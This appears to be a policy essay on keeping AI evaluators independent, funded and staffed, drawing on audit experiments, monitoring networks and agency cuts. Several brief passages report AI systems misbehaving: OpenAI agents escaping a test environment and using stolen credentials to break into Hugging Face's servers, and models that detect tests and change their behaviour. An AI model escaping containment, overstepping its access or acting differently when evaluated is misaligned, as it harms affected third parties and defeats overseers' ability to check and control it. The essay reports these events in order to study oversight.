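A month before that report, a panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing, though nobody died. The FAA's head told senators that the agency had been too "hands off" and had relied too much on checking paperwork. The missing bolts were a manufacturing fault, so the incident isn't direct evidence of whether the new rules on certifying designs work. The FAA had taken over the final safety sign-off for each new MAX in 2019, but in September 2025 it began letting Boeing do some of these sign-offs again.

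### The Gujarat audit experiment

Neither case shows what would have happened under different rules. The best evidence on that comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured pollution and reported to the state's regulator. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their licences for false reports. But factories chose and paid their auditors, and competition drove the average price down to about 24,000 rupees (around $480 at the time). That was less than the measurements cost, so some auditors probably never took them.

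The researchers worked with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 factories, and they randomly placed 233 of them in a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real cost.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits and repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a few weeks. The researchers call these back-checks.
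4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

At the end of the second year, the team made back-checks in both groups:

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 5% |
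| Dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that back-checks found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

("Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.)

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result.

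The factories also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account from J-PAL, the research network behind the study. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because honest reports led factories to cut pollution only where they expected a penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above it.

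The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other, since an auditor on higher pay could keep the money and go on inventing readings if nobody checked. They also warn that the effect could fade after two years if auditors and back-checkers began to collude.

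The regulator approved changes to the scheme in 2012, according to 3ie, which funded the study. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across Gujarat. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's national audit rules of August 2025 also include random selection. But Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country still needs pooled fees, so that companies don't pay their auditors directly. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for gaps on authority and transparency.

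### Using the same design for AI

An AI version could work like this. Developers pay into a common fund, a public office assigns each new model to a qualified evaluator at random, and a second evaluator repeats a fifth of the tests without warning. If the first evaluator falsifies k results and every back-check of a false result exposes it, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.8ᵏ

Repeating a randomly chosen fifth of the test runs would give a 49% chance of catching at least one false result if there were three, and an 89% chance if there were ten. The team budgeted earlier spends about $58,000 on computing to run all its tests on one model, so repeating a fifth of the runs for 12 models would cost about $140,000 a year.

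AI is harder to audit this way than factory smoke, though. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but very few organisations can test the most advanced models, so random assignment would often mean choosing from three or four. A back-check can catch an invented score, but it can't easily show whether an evaluator tried hard enough to bring out a dangerous ability. Whoever does the back-check would also need access to the same version of the model.

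### Access on the company's terms

Control over access is probably the strongest hold that AI companies have over evaluators. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's permission to test o3 before its release, and got it about three weeks before the launch. For its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR received unusually sensitive information from OpenAI, and in return had to let the company's legal and communications staff approve the text. METR disclosed this and said that none of its other published reports had needed such approval.

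Contracts can also hide a funder's role. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics, and could see most of its problems. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score on the test. Some mathematicians who wrote problems for the test didn't know about the arrangement, and Epoch AI admitted it should have been more open.

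Companies do have good reasons for some restrictions. A report on how a model helps with a cyberattack could help attackers, and early access reveals trade secrets. But an evaluator can accept limits on dangerous details without letting a company control its conclusions. Before starting work, it should ask for:

- access for a fixed period that continues after release, with notice before it ends
- the right to choose its own tests and talk to the staff who built the model
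- a short deadline, such as 14 days, for the company to correct facts and request the removal of dangerous details
- the right to publish its conclusions, and the terms of access, without approval

A company can refuse to sign an evaluator's terms, and a small evaluator that insists on them may lose the work to one that doesn't. Evaluators would have more bargaining power if they agreed on the same minimum terms. The EU has a stronger remedy, since its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models and fine companies that refuse.

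Access also may not be enough. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and argues that disclosure solves less as systems become more capable. A court could examine a simple sentencing program if its maker revealed the formula. But some advanced models can detect a test and change their behaviour, so even an evaluator fully independent of a company can reach the wrong conclusion about its model. Seeing the model's internal values and training records doesn't solve this. Rost calls the pattern a hypothesis, since one person made all the ratings and the most capable systems in the sample also had some of the weakest institutions.

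### Rating platforms that become businesses

Credit-rating agencies have faced a similar conflict for decades. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

The best-known example in AI is LMArena, originally called Chatbot Arena. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley helped start it in 2023 as a free site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It became a company in 2025, raised $100 million, and began selling evaluations to AI developers, whose models it also ranks.

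That April, researchers led by Shivalika Singh reported that some large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each have a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be around 20 points too high until new votes correct it. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis and said its policy on private testing was public. The practice began before LMArena sold evaluations, so sales can't have caused it. But now that developers are customers, the company has more to lose by stopping a practice they like.

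A platform in this position could publish how many versions each developer tested, and separate the people who set the ranking rules from those who sell services. Neither step would remove the conflict of interest, but users could better judge the scores.

### People who move between companies and evaluators

People often move between AI companies and the bodies that test them. Paul Christiano, for example, worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, and then led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute. Without such people, many evaluators would have trouble understanding the systems they test.

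Research on whether these moves distort oversight is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher while there, perhaps to show off their skills. An AI evaluator might likewise try to impress a future employer by finding a serious flaw, or might stay quiet about one to please them.

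A two-year ban on joining any AI company would limit the risk but drive away many good candidates. A narrower rule would stop staff from working on a company if they hold its shares, are discussing a job there, or left it within the past year. Shares deserve particular attention because a former employee of an AI company may own stock worth far more than an evaluator's salary.

### The OpenAI dismissals

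Outside evaluators also depend on people inside a company willing to talk to them. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

In October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it could not work without a high degree of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

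Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep it possible to monitor AI systems. The three wrote in a letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also warned that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and urged it to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

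EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the case as a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators. The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule, OpenAI may have applied a vague one to people who caused it trouble, or both may be partly true. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators, as Boeing's delegated staff were about reporting pressure put on them.

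A written agreement could prevent some of these disputes by letting staff know the rules in advance, while still allowing the company to protect its secrets. It would specify which employees may talk to the evaluator, what they may share, and whom they can ask when they are unsure. If the company wanted to discipline one of them over this work, someone outside their management, such as an independent board member, would review the case first.

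### Steering by governments

Governments can steer an oversight body too, often legitimately. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, narrowed AISI's mission when he renamed it in February 2025. It would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The government argued that protecting people from crime and threats to national security should come first. AISI kept much of its earlier work, including research on whether models could copy themselves and escape human control.

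The US government went further when it turned its institute into CAISI that June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI would focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and examine foreign AI for hidden dangers.

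There is a good case for a narrower mission. Governments have secret information about weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators lack, while universities can study bias. A small institute that avoids the most partisan subjects may also be more likely to survive a change of government. Critics reply that biased systems harm people now, and that a ministry can cite "security" to drop any work it finds inconvenient.

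One part of CAISI's mission looks more like that of the old offshore regulator. Lutnick also made it responsible for guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI therefore tests American companies and defends their interests abroad. This doesn't prove capture, since a government can sincerely think foreign rules harm the public. But another office in the Commerce Department could take over the work of defending companies, which would make CAISI's test results easier to trust.

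The administration's decision in June 2026 to stop CAISI from publishing its assessments of models is more worrying than the new mission, because voters can judge an announced mission but not unpublished results. A law could require an institute to publish its testing plan each year and its results within, say, 90 days. If officials withheld something for security reasons, they would have to give it to a legislative committee and say publicly that they had done so. Ministers could still change the institute's priorities, but they would have to do it openly.

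## Winning users who will defend the work in quiet years

An oversight body can be fully independent and still lose its funding because nobody would miss it. Public alarm brings in funding for the first few years and then fades, as the issue-attention cycle predicts. Yet some oversight bodies have lasted 30 to 70 years, mostly without a crisis to keep them in the news, perhaps partly because particular people use their work and would be worse off without it.

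### Reforms that people have invested in

Eric Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), asks why some US reforms last while others are reversed or eroded. His six cases are taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation, emissions trading, the welfare state and government purchasing. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, points out that these reforms serve the general public without a powerful interest group behind them. That makes them a fair comparison for AI oversight.

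Patashnik argues that a reform lasts if it breaks up the old arrangement of committees, agencies and lobbies and gives people reasons to build on the new one. After Congress let airlines choose their own routes and fares in 1978, they bought planes and built hubs for the new market, so going back would have cost them a lot. Congress also closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which left no agency to bring the old rules back. The 1986 tax reform, which removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, did worse because the same congressional committees could still hand out new breaks, and over the years they did.

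Giving people a benefit may not be enough to make them defend it. President Johnson expected older Americans to mobilise to defend Medicare, their public health insurance, and Patashnik and Zelizer call the program a tremendous political success. But in 1988 Congress added new coverage and charged older people for it, including many who already had similar insurance. They protested, and Congress repealed the law the next year. Galvin and Thurston (2020) warn that politicians too easily assume a new law will create its own supporters.

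Users' investment in a policy can also stop protecting it. Under the emissions-trading law of 1990, power companies bought and sold permits to emit sulphur dioxide, and many planned their plants around the market. Later court rulings and pollution rules made the permits nearly worthless. Emissions stayed low because other rules replaced the market.

Most of Patashnik's cases also involve money that somebody can make or lose. Few people have a financial stake in oversight, so an oversight body usually has to offer some group something it needs regularly.

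### Four long-lived bodies

| Body | Founded | Who pays | Yearly budget | Regular users | Worst threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban monitoring network | 1996 | Countries that signed the treaty | $139.3 million in 2026, including headquarters | Governments, tsunami warning centres, scientists | Unpaid dues and ageing stations |
| Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record | 1958 | US agencies, with some private gifts | About $350,000 for one of its two programs around 2013 | Climate scientists and governments | Cuts that led to a gap in 1964, and a closure proposal in 2025 |
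| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | 1979 | US nuclear plant operators | About $100 million around 2010 | Plant operators and their insurer | Operators who ignored it in the 1980s |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) | 1959 | Car insurers | Tens of millions of dollars | Insurers, car buyers, carmakers | Tests that almost every new car passes |

### The test-ban monitoring network

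The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), 188 countries have signed the treaty, but nine of the 44 have not ratified it. One of the nine is Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023 (Kimball, *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, 2025).

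CTBTO, the Vienna commission that runs the monitoring network in the meantime, lists 293 certified stations out of a planned 321 in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The stations record ground tremors and sound waves and sample the air for radioactive dust and gas.

The same tremors can signal a tsunami. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 killed more than 230,000 people, the commission began sending live data to warning centres. Kalinowski (2015) describes tsunami warning as the most widespread civil use of the network. Twenty-three centres in 22 countries now have agreements to receive the data, the most recent in Peru, according to CTBTO's *Tsunami Early Warning*. CTBTO says its data can arrive up to three minutes sooner than data from some other sources.

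In Washington, though, the network's best defenders seem to have been people who wanted it for its original purpose. When the US fell behind on its dues in 2007, The Washington Times (2007) reported that intelligence officials wanted the stations because the US could not put its own in places such as Iran and China. Ten years later, the treaty's opponents in Congress tried to restrict US payments, which had covered 22% of the 2016 budget, but even their bills exempted the stations.

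The bills left out the data centre that processes the readings. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission Verification Regime at Risk* (2017) objected that most countries could do little with raw data. The final law allowed money for the stations and for sharing the analysis, according to a Council for a Livable World summary. The Arms Control Association's *Final NDAA Restricts CTBTO Funding* judged that the network's funding might stay about the same. The restriction has been awkward enough that Foster (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed repealing it in June.

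So members of Congress who disliked the treaty kept paying for its monitors. This is good evidence that users can protect a body's work, but weaker evidence that by-products can, since tsunami warning seems to have played little part in the argument.

The network's finances are now getting worse. By the end of 2025, CTBTO had collected 84.3% of that year's dollar dues, down from 95.4% a year earlier, and 83.5% of its euro dues. If the dues matched the budget, about $22 million, or 16%, was unpaid. Some of this may arrive late. Member countries also froze the 2026 budget at the 2025 level, although many stations have equipment near or past the end of its planned life. CTBTO made 18 urgent purchases in 2025 for stations that had failed or might soon fail.

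The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty makes host countries pay to run its auxiliary seismic stations. The treaty's organization, CTBTO, says this has been a significant challenge for developing countries that have no national network to maintain the stations. The EU and several governments have had to help, and two stations in Indonesia resumed operations only in 2025. Each host country pays for data that benefits all users, though it may hardly use the data itself. An international network of AI safety institutes would have the same weakness if each country paid for its own part of a shared test.

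The treaty behind the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has been in force since 1997, but it has not secured the organisation's income. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because of the US, and might have to pause work on destroying munitions in Syria. Its users are mostly foreign ministries, which need it when there is an accusation to investigate. The test-ban network has daily users and a smaller shortfall, but the difference is not large and the two figures come from different years, so they are weak evidence that daily users protect funding.

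Users of the data also can't save the treaty. President Trump has threatened to resume US nuclear testing, and if several countries resumed testing, a network built to verify a ban might have trouble keeping its members.

### The Mauna Loa record

In 1958 the chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring atmospheric carbon dioxide at an observatory on Hawaii's Mauna Loa volcano. The first money came from the International Geophysical Year, a short, coordinated research program in 1957 and 1958. The record shows how fast the gas is building up, and climate scientists everywhere rely on it.

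Federal budget cuts hit the Weather Bureau, which ran the observatory, in 1963 (Hawaiʻi Public Radio, 2025). Measurements stopped early the next year, and the monthly record has no values for February to April 1964, so Mongabay's *Trump's budget would end 7 decades of climate data collection* (2025) isn't quite right to describe the observatory as recording every day for nearly 70 years. Scientists can estimate the missing months because carbon dioxide follows a regular seasonal pattern. A gap in a record of AI misuse would be much harder to fill, because nobody could assume that the missing months resembled the ones around them.

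Fame did not make the work secure. Morgan and Keeling (2025) write that Keeling kept it going on "a running hodgepodge of short-term grants" until 2005. His son Ralph, Morgan's coauthor, took over the program at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. Ralph told Scientific American (*Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*) that he had received about $700,000 a year until the National Science Foundation stopped its share. He then cut staff and got by on about $350,000. Physics Today's *Atmospheric monitoring program suffers funding loss* (2013) reports that Scripps appealed for donations on Twitter that year.

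The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has made its own carbon dioxide measurements at Mauna Loa since 1974, so that record would have continued even if Scripps had run out of money. But NOAA did not duplicate the Scripps record of atmospheric oxygen, which was therefore in more danger than the famous carbon dioxide record.

Both programs also depend on the same site. When lava cut the observatory's road and power in November 2022, both had to move temporarily to a neighbouring volcano. In 2025 the White House proposed to stop funding the observatory, along with much of the US greenhouse-gas network (UNSW, *Mauna Loa observatory captured the reality of climate change*, 2025). Hawaiʻi Public Radio reported that by August of that year, lawmakers had left NOAA's budget largely intact.

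The Mauna Loa record does not fit Patashnik's account very well. Thousands of scientists use it, but they get it free and have no budget to pay for it. It survived partly because one family spent two careers looking for money. An AI oversight body with free public data could be in the same position, widely cited and always short of funds. The record's length helps protect it, because no later grant could recreate a 68-year series. A five-year record of how AI agents fail has less of this protection.

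### INPO and the nuclear insurers

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, US nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. They feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. INPO's inspectors, some of them on loan from other plants, visit each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 (best) to 5.

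Nuclear plant operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A separate federal law requires all the other operators to contribute if an accident costs more than one operator's liability insurance covers, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. Each company therefore has a direct interest in how the others run their plants, as the title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, suggests.

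Insurance was not always enough to give INPO's private ratings force. INPO warned the Philadelphia Electric Company for years about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, but little changed until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant shut in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and senior executives left.

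Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the government tightened its own rules over the same period, so nobody can say how much.

INPO keeps its ratings confidential, partly so that plant staff will admit mistakes. The public therefore can't check whether it rates its members too leniently, which is a serious weakness in a body the industry funds. Its income also depends on the industry's size, and 13 US reactors closed between 2013 and 2022.

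After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, a presidential commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, separate from the American Petroleum Institute. The industry instead opened its Center for Offshore Safety inside that trade group in 2011. Oil companies did not share liability as nuclear operators did, so they had less to lose from another company's bad inspection. AI developers are probably more like the oil companies at the moment. A disaster at one of them might bring strict rules for everyone, but the others would not have to pay for the damage.

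### IIHS and tests that stay difficult

US car insurers founded IIHS in 1959, at first mainly to support other groups' road-safety work. It became a research body in the late 1960s and opened a crash-test centre in 1992. Insurers fund IIHS because injuries and damaged cars cost them money. Carmakers don't pay for its safety ratings, but they advertise the good ones, and some buyers check the ratings before choosing a car.

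Crash tests saturate too, though more slowly than AI tests. When nearly every car does well on a test, IIHS introduces a harder one. In 2012 it added a test in which only a quarter of the car's front hits the barrier, and three of the first 11 models were rated acceptable or better. In 2021 it made its side test tougher, and only one of the first 20 small SUVs earned a good rating. Carmakers redesigned their cars each time.

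IIHS found that drivers of cars rated good in its older frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. IIHS has an interest in that result, and people who buy highly rated cars may also drive more carefully. Still, few AI evaluators can show any link between their scores and real-world harm. Insurers can make that link because they also hold the claims. A sister organisation of IIHS has collected insurers' claims since 1972, so researchers can compare laboratory results with what happened on the road.

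### Pandemic preparedness

Nobody doubts that preparing for pandemics is worthwhile, and yet the money comes and goes. The Hospital Preparedness Program helps US hospitals get ready for disasters and outbreaks. Congress started it after the attacks of 2001, including the anthrax letters. These are its approximate regular budgets, without one-off emergency money:

| Fiscal year | Budget | In 2004 prices |
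|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $135 million | $142 million |
| 2004 | $515 million | $515 million |
| 2007 | $474 million | $432 million |
| 2012 | $380 million | $313 million |
| 2014 | $255 million | $204 million |
| 2020 | $276 million | $201 million |
| 2023 | $305 million | $189 million |

By 2014 the program's budget had lost about 60% of its value. Congress approved very large sums during the COVID-19 pandemic, as it had for bird flu, swine flu and Ebola. But in 2023, after the disease had killed more than a million Americans, the regular budget still bought slightly less than it had in 2014. Emergency money can buy masks and vaccines, but hospitals need steady budgets to keep trained staff.

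PREDICT was a US Agency for International Development project to find animal viruses that might spread to people. It started in 2009, cost about $200 million over ten years, and trained laboratory staff in about 30 countries. Its funding ended in September 2019, about three months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first COVID-19 cases. The agency gave it a six-month emergency extension in spring 2020.

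PREDICT had reached the end of its second five-year term and the agency was planning a successor, though commentators often cite the program's end as a disastrous cut. In ten years the program had found more than 100 new coronaviruses but not the one that caused the pandemic, and another few months would probably not have changed that. The more likely loss was trained staff, many of whom had moved on by the time governments needed them.

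Flu surveillance has done better. Since 1952 a network of laboratories under the World Health Organization has tracked which strains are spreading, and twice a year experts use its findings to recommend what should go into flu vaccines. Manufacturers can't make a useful vaccine without these recommendations. Since 2012 they and other companies have contributed about $28 million a year, half the network's estimated running costs. The work also helps countries spot a new pandemic strain. Unlike PREDICT, the network has users who need its results every six months, whether or not there is an outbreak.

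### How far to trust the pattern

Four survivors with users do not prove that users keep a body alive. They are a selected sample, like the old agencies that Kaufman counted. Suppose 80% of all monitoring bodies have regular outside users, and users make no difference to survival. The chance that four randomly chosen survivors all have them would still be:

0.8⁴ = 41%

Some of the bodies that closed clearly had users too, though we don't know how many did. Chemical companies supported CFATS, but one senator still let it lapse. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote for Congress, which closed it. The Bureau of Mines is more encouraging. When Congress shut it, its mineral statistics went to the US Geological Survey and its mine-safety research eventually went to the federal occupational-health institute. The work survived because businesses used the statistics and miners needed the research.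 An oversight body's staff may care a lot about whether the body itself survives, but the public mostly needs its work to continue.

Users probably make it harder to end a function deliberately. They help much less against a missed deadline or a single determined opponent, and they may not notice a slow decline.

Users can also pull a body away from its purpose. The tsunami centres get data from 164 seismic and underwater-sound stations, about half the planned network. They have no use for the stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, and would cut them if given the choice, even though these stations provide the best proof that an explosion was nuclear. Similarly, a company buying a customer-service chatbot wants to know how often it gives wrong answers, but has little reason to care whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. An evaluator that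 depends on such customers for funding could end up with excellent chatbot tests but no biologists to assess the weapons risk.

Selling the results together reduces this risk. Countries that want the tremor data pay dues to a body that also runs the air samplers, so demand for the tremor data helps support the unpopular air sampling. An AI evaluator could likewise refuse to certify a model for ordinary business use until it had finished the tests for dangerous abilities. It should also publish the share of its budget that goes to those tests each year, so that outsiders notice if it falls.

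### Who could depend on AI oversight

Some of the pieces already exist in late 2026, but most are weak.

| Possible user | Already in place | Not yet in place |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | A few policies for AI failures, some priced with the help of private tests | A duty for large developers to hold insurance tied to independent tests |
| Government purchasers | White House instructions for US agencies to test high-impact AI before using it | A rule that agencies buy only models that an outside body has tested |
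| Courts | Lawsuits over harm from AI | A law that makes independent test results count for or against a developer |
| Regulators | EU duties for developers to evaluate the most capable models | A US duty to submit models for testing |
| Readers of fixed reports | The *International AI Safety Report*, with editions in 2025 and 2026 | Legal deadlines for CAISI and AISI to publish their results |
| Users of incident data | Public databases, and compulsory reports of serious incidents in California | A shared international record with confidential reports of near misses |

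The German insurer Munich Re has covered failures of AI products since 2018. In 2025 two start-ups, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, began combining AI insurance with their own checks. This arrangement resembles the link between INPO and its insurer, but on a tiny scale. Much of the industry is moving away from covering AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes harm from generative AI from ordinary business policies. Companies that still want cover may have to pay for testing, or they may go without.

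Insurers also care only about losses they would have to pay for. If a developer has $500 million of cover and its model causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer pays 1%. Premiums therefore give the developer much less reason to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent ordinary accidents. A shared liability pool like the nuclear one would give developers a stronger interest in each other's safety, but Congress would have to create it. The pool would also need a way to decide which companies belong, which is easier with reactors than with AI models.

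Governments are probably the easiest users to win, because they already buy a lot of AI and can change their own purchasing rules without regulating anyone. Since April 2025, the White House has told agencies to test AI that affects people's rights or safety before using it. Agencies can run these tests themselves, so the rule creates no steady demand for CAISI.

Shared testing would save money. With the figures from the budget for a small team, computing for 12 models costs about $700,000. If 40 agencies each ran the same tests separately, they would spend:

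40 × 12 × $58,146 = $27.9 million

Most agencies would do fewer tests or none, so the real saving would be smaller. But once an agency's purchasing staff rely on a shared result, closing the institute leaves them with a job they have no budget for. Those staff also work inside the government, so budget officials will hear from them. Developers may treat the test as a formality, as often happens with compliance checks, and press for an easy one. The body that runs the test should therefore not earn more by approving more models.

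SB 813, a 2025 California bill that did not pass that year, would have given developers certified by approved private bodies some protection in lawsuits over harm. Such a law would create strong demand for certificates, perhaps too strong, since a lenient certifier would attract the most customers. A safer version would let courts treat a failed or missing test as evidence of carelessness, without treating a pass as proof of care. Developers would still want the test, but they would have less to gain from a weak one.

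**Regulators.** The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A voluntary code that many large developers have signed also calls for outside evaluators in many cases. Together, these create demand for evaluators that doesn't depend on news coverage. CAISI has no similar source of demand, because US developers can decline its tests.

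People plan around a report that comes out on the same date each year, and they notice if it doesn't appear. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the state to publish a yearly summary of serious incidents, starting in 2027. The state must remove identifying details, which will make the summary less useful to insurers and researchers, but it will at least show whether the number of incidents is rising. By contrast, as long as CAISI can't publish its assessments, a hospital or city council can't come to rely on them and has no reason to defend CAISI's budget.

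Incident records become more valuable as they get longer, so they suit an oversight body that wants to be hard to replace. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are free to search, but both rely heavily on news reports, so they will miss more incidents if journalists lose interest. Reports from developers and insurers would not have that problem. To make its records useful, the body should keep definitions stable, note every change, and give each incident a permanent number that others can cite.

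AISI has already won users with Inspect, the free evaluation software it released in 2024. METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators use it. If AISI closed, they could keep the code but would have to maintain it themselves. That gives them a practical reason to support AISI, though more for its software team than for the scientists who test for dangerous abilities.

An oversight body can find out how much support it has before a crisis. Once a year, managers could ask their ten most important users which decisions relied on the work, what they would do if it stopped, and whether they would say so publicly. A department that delayed a purchase because of a test result is a real user, but one that reads the reports with interest and would do nothing differently without them probably won't write to the budget committee to defend the work.

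## Keeping skilled staff and testing that the work is still done

An oversight body can lose the ability to do its job while it keeps its name and office and still publishes reports. This is called hollowing out, and the body's users may defend it against budget cuts without noticing that it has happened. The usual causes are staff departures, unfilled posts, know-how that leaves with particular people, and findings that nobody has to respond to.

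Ordinary turnover reduces how much work a team can do. If four people leave a team of 20 each year and each replacement takes six months to arrive, two posts are empty on average. If newcomers also get little done in their first six months, the team does the work of about 16 people. A hiring freeze or a round of dismissals would reduce that further.

### A research agency cut from 192 people to 22

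The Institute of Education Sciences measures how well US schools are doing and which education programs work. GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences*, an audit from December 1, 2026, describes how the Department of Education cut the institute from 192 staff to 22 in about a year. The department dismissed 106 of the 170 people who left. Another 54 retired, many of them early, and probably took a lot of experience with them. The institute's statistics centre went from 104 people to 12. The department also ended 108 of the institute's contracts without consulting its acting director.

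In March 2025 the department decided that IES needed 20 people to meet its legal duties, but neither the department nor IES could give GAO any analysis supporting that number. By September, IES was hiring again. It has since hired at least nine people, at least seven of whom had lost their jobs in the cuts, and advertised at least 12 more posts. Together, these make at least 21 posts, more than the total staff the department had said IES needed. A year later, two people were covering five of the six leadership positions, and IES still had no plan for which staff it needed.

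An Education Department spokesperson replied that GAO's audit ignores "the bigger picture" (Blake, 2026, *Layoffs Put Education Department’s Research Arm “At Risk”*). Officials describe the cuts as part of a wider effort to rethink the institute's work. GAO concludes only that research and statistics may be at risk, not that they have become worse. Errors in education statistics could take years to discover.

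### CISA and the employee who sent the warnings

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lost nearly 1,000 people, about a third of its staff, by mid-2025. This figure comes from press reports cited in a letter from members of Congress asking GAO to investigate (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026). That November, CISA's acting director told staff that about 40% of posts in key areas were vacant, according to a memo obtained by Cybersecurity Dive.

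David Stern, one of the people who left later, was the only CISA employee sending organisations warnings of impending ransomware attacks. Criminals often spend some time inside an organisation's network before locking its computers for ransom, and CISA tries to warn the victim during that time. It sent more than 2,100 of these warnings in 2024. CISA's parent department, DHS, ordered Stern to move to another agency in Boston or quit, and he resigned in December 2025.

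CISA told Cybersecurity Dive that the program continues, and one source said the agency was preparing several people to take over. But the program relied on tips from security researchers who trusted Stern, and another source said those relationships "won't be portable to someone new". Publishing the number of warnings sent each month would show whether the work has continued.

CISA has been slow to rebuild its staff. It announced a plan in March 2026 to hire more than 300 people, and by September it was preparing to hire about 250, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*. Meanwhile, the administration's fiscal 2027 budget proposed eliminating nearly 900 more positions. Good candidates have other offers, and some will avoid an agency that might dismiss them within a year. Industry leaders and local officials have complained of "reduced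 responsiveness and support", according to Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*.

The acting director at the time told Congress that capability is "measured by outcomes, not head count", Cybersecurity Dive reported. This is a fair principle because a smaller agency can sometimes do the same work, but it only helps if somebody measures the outcomes.

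### Pay and hiring at the AI institutes

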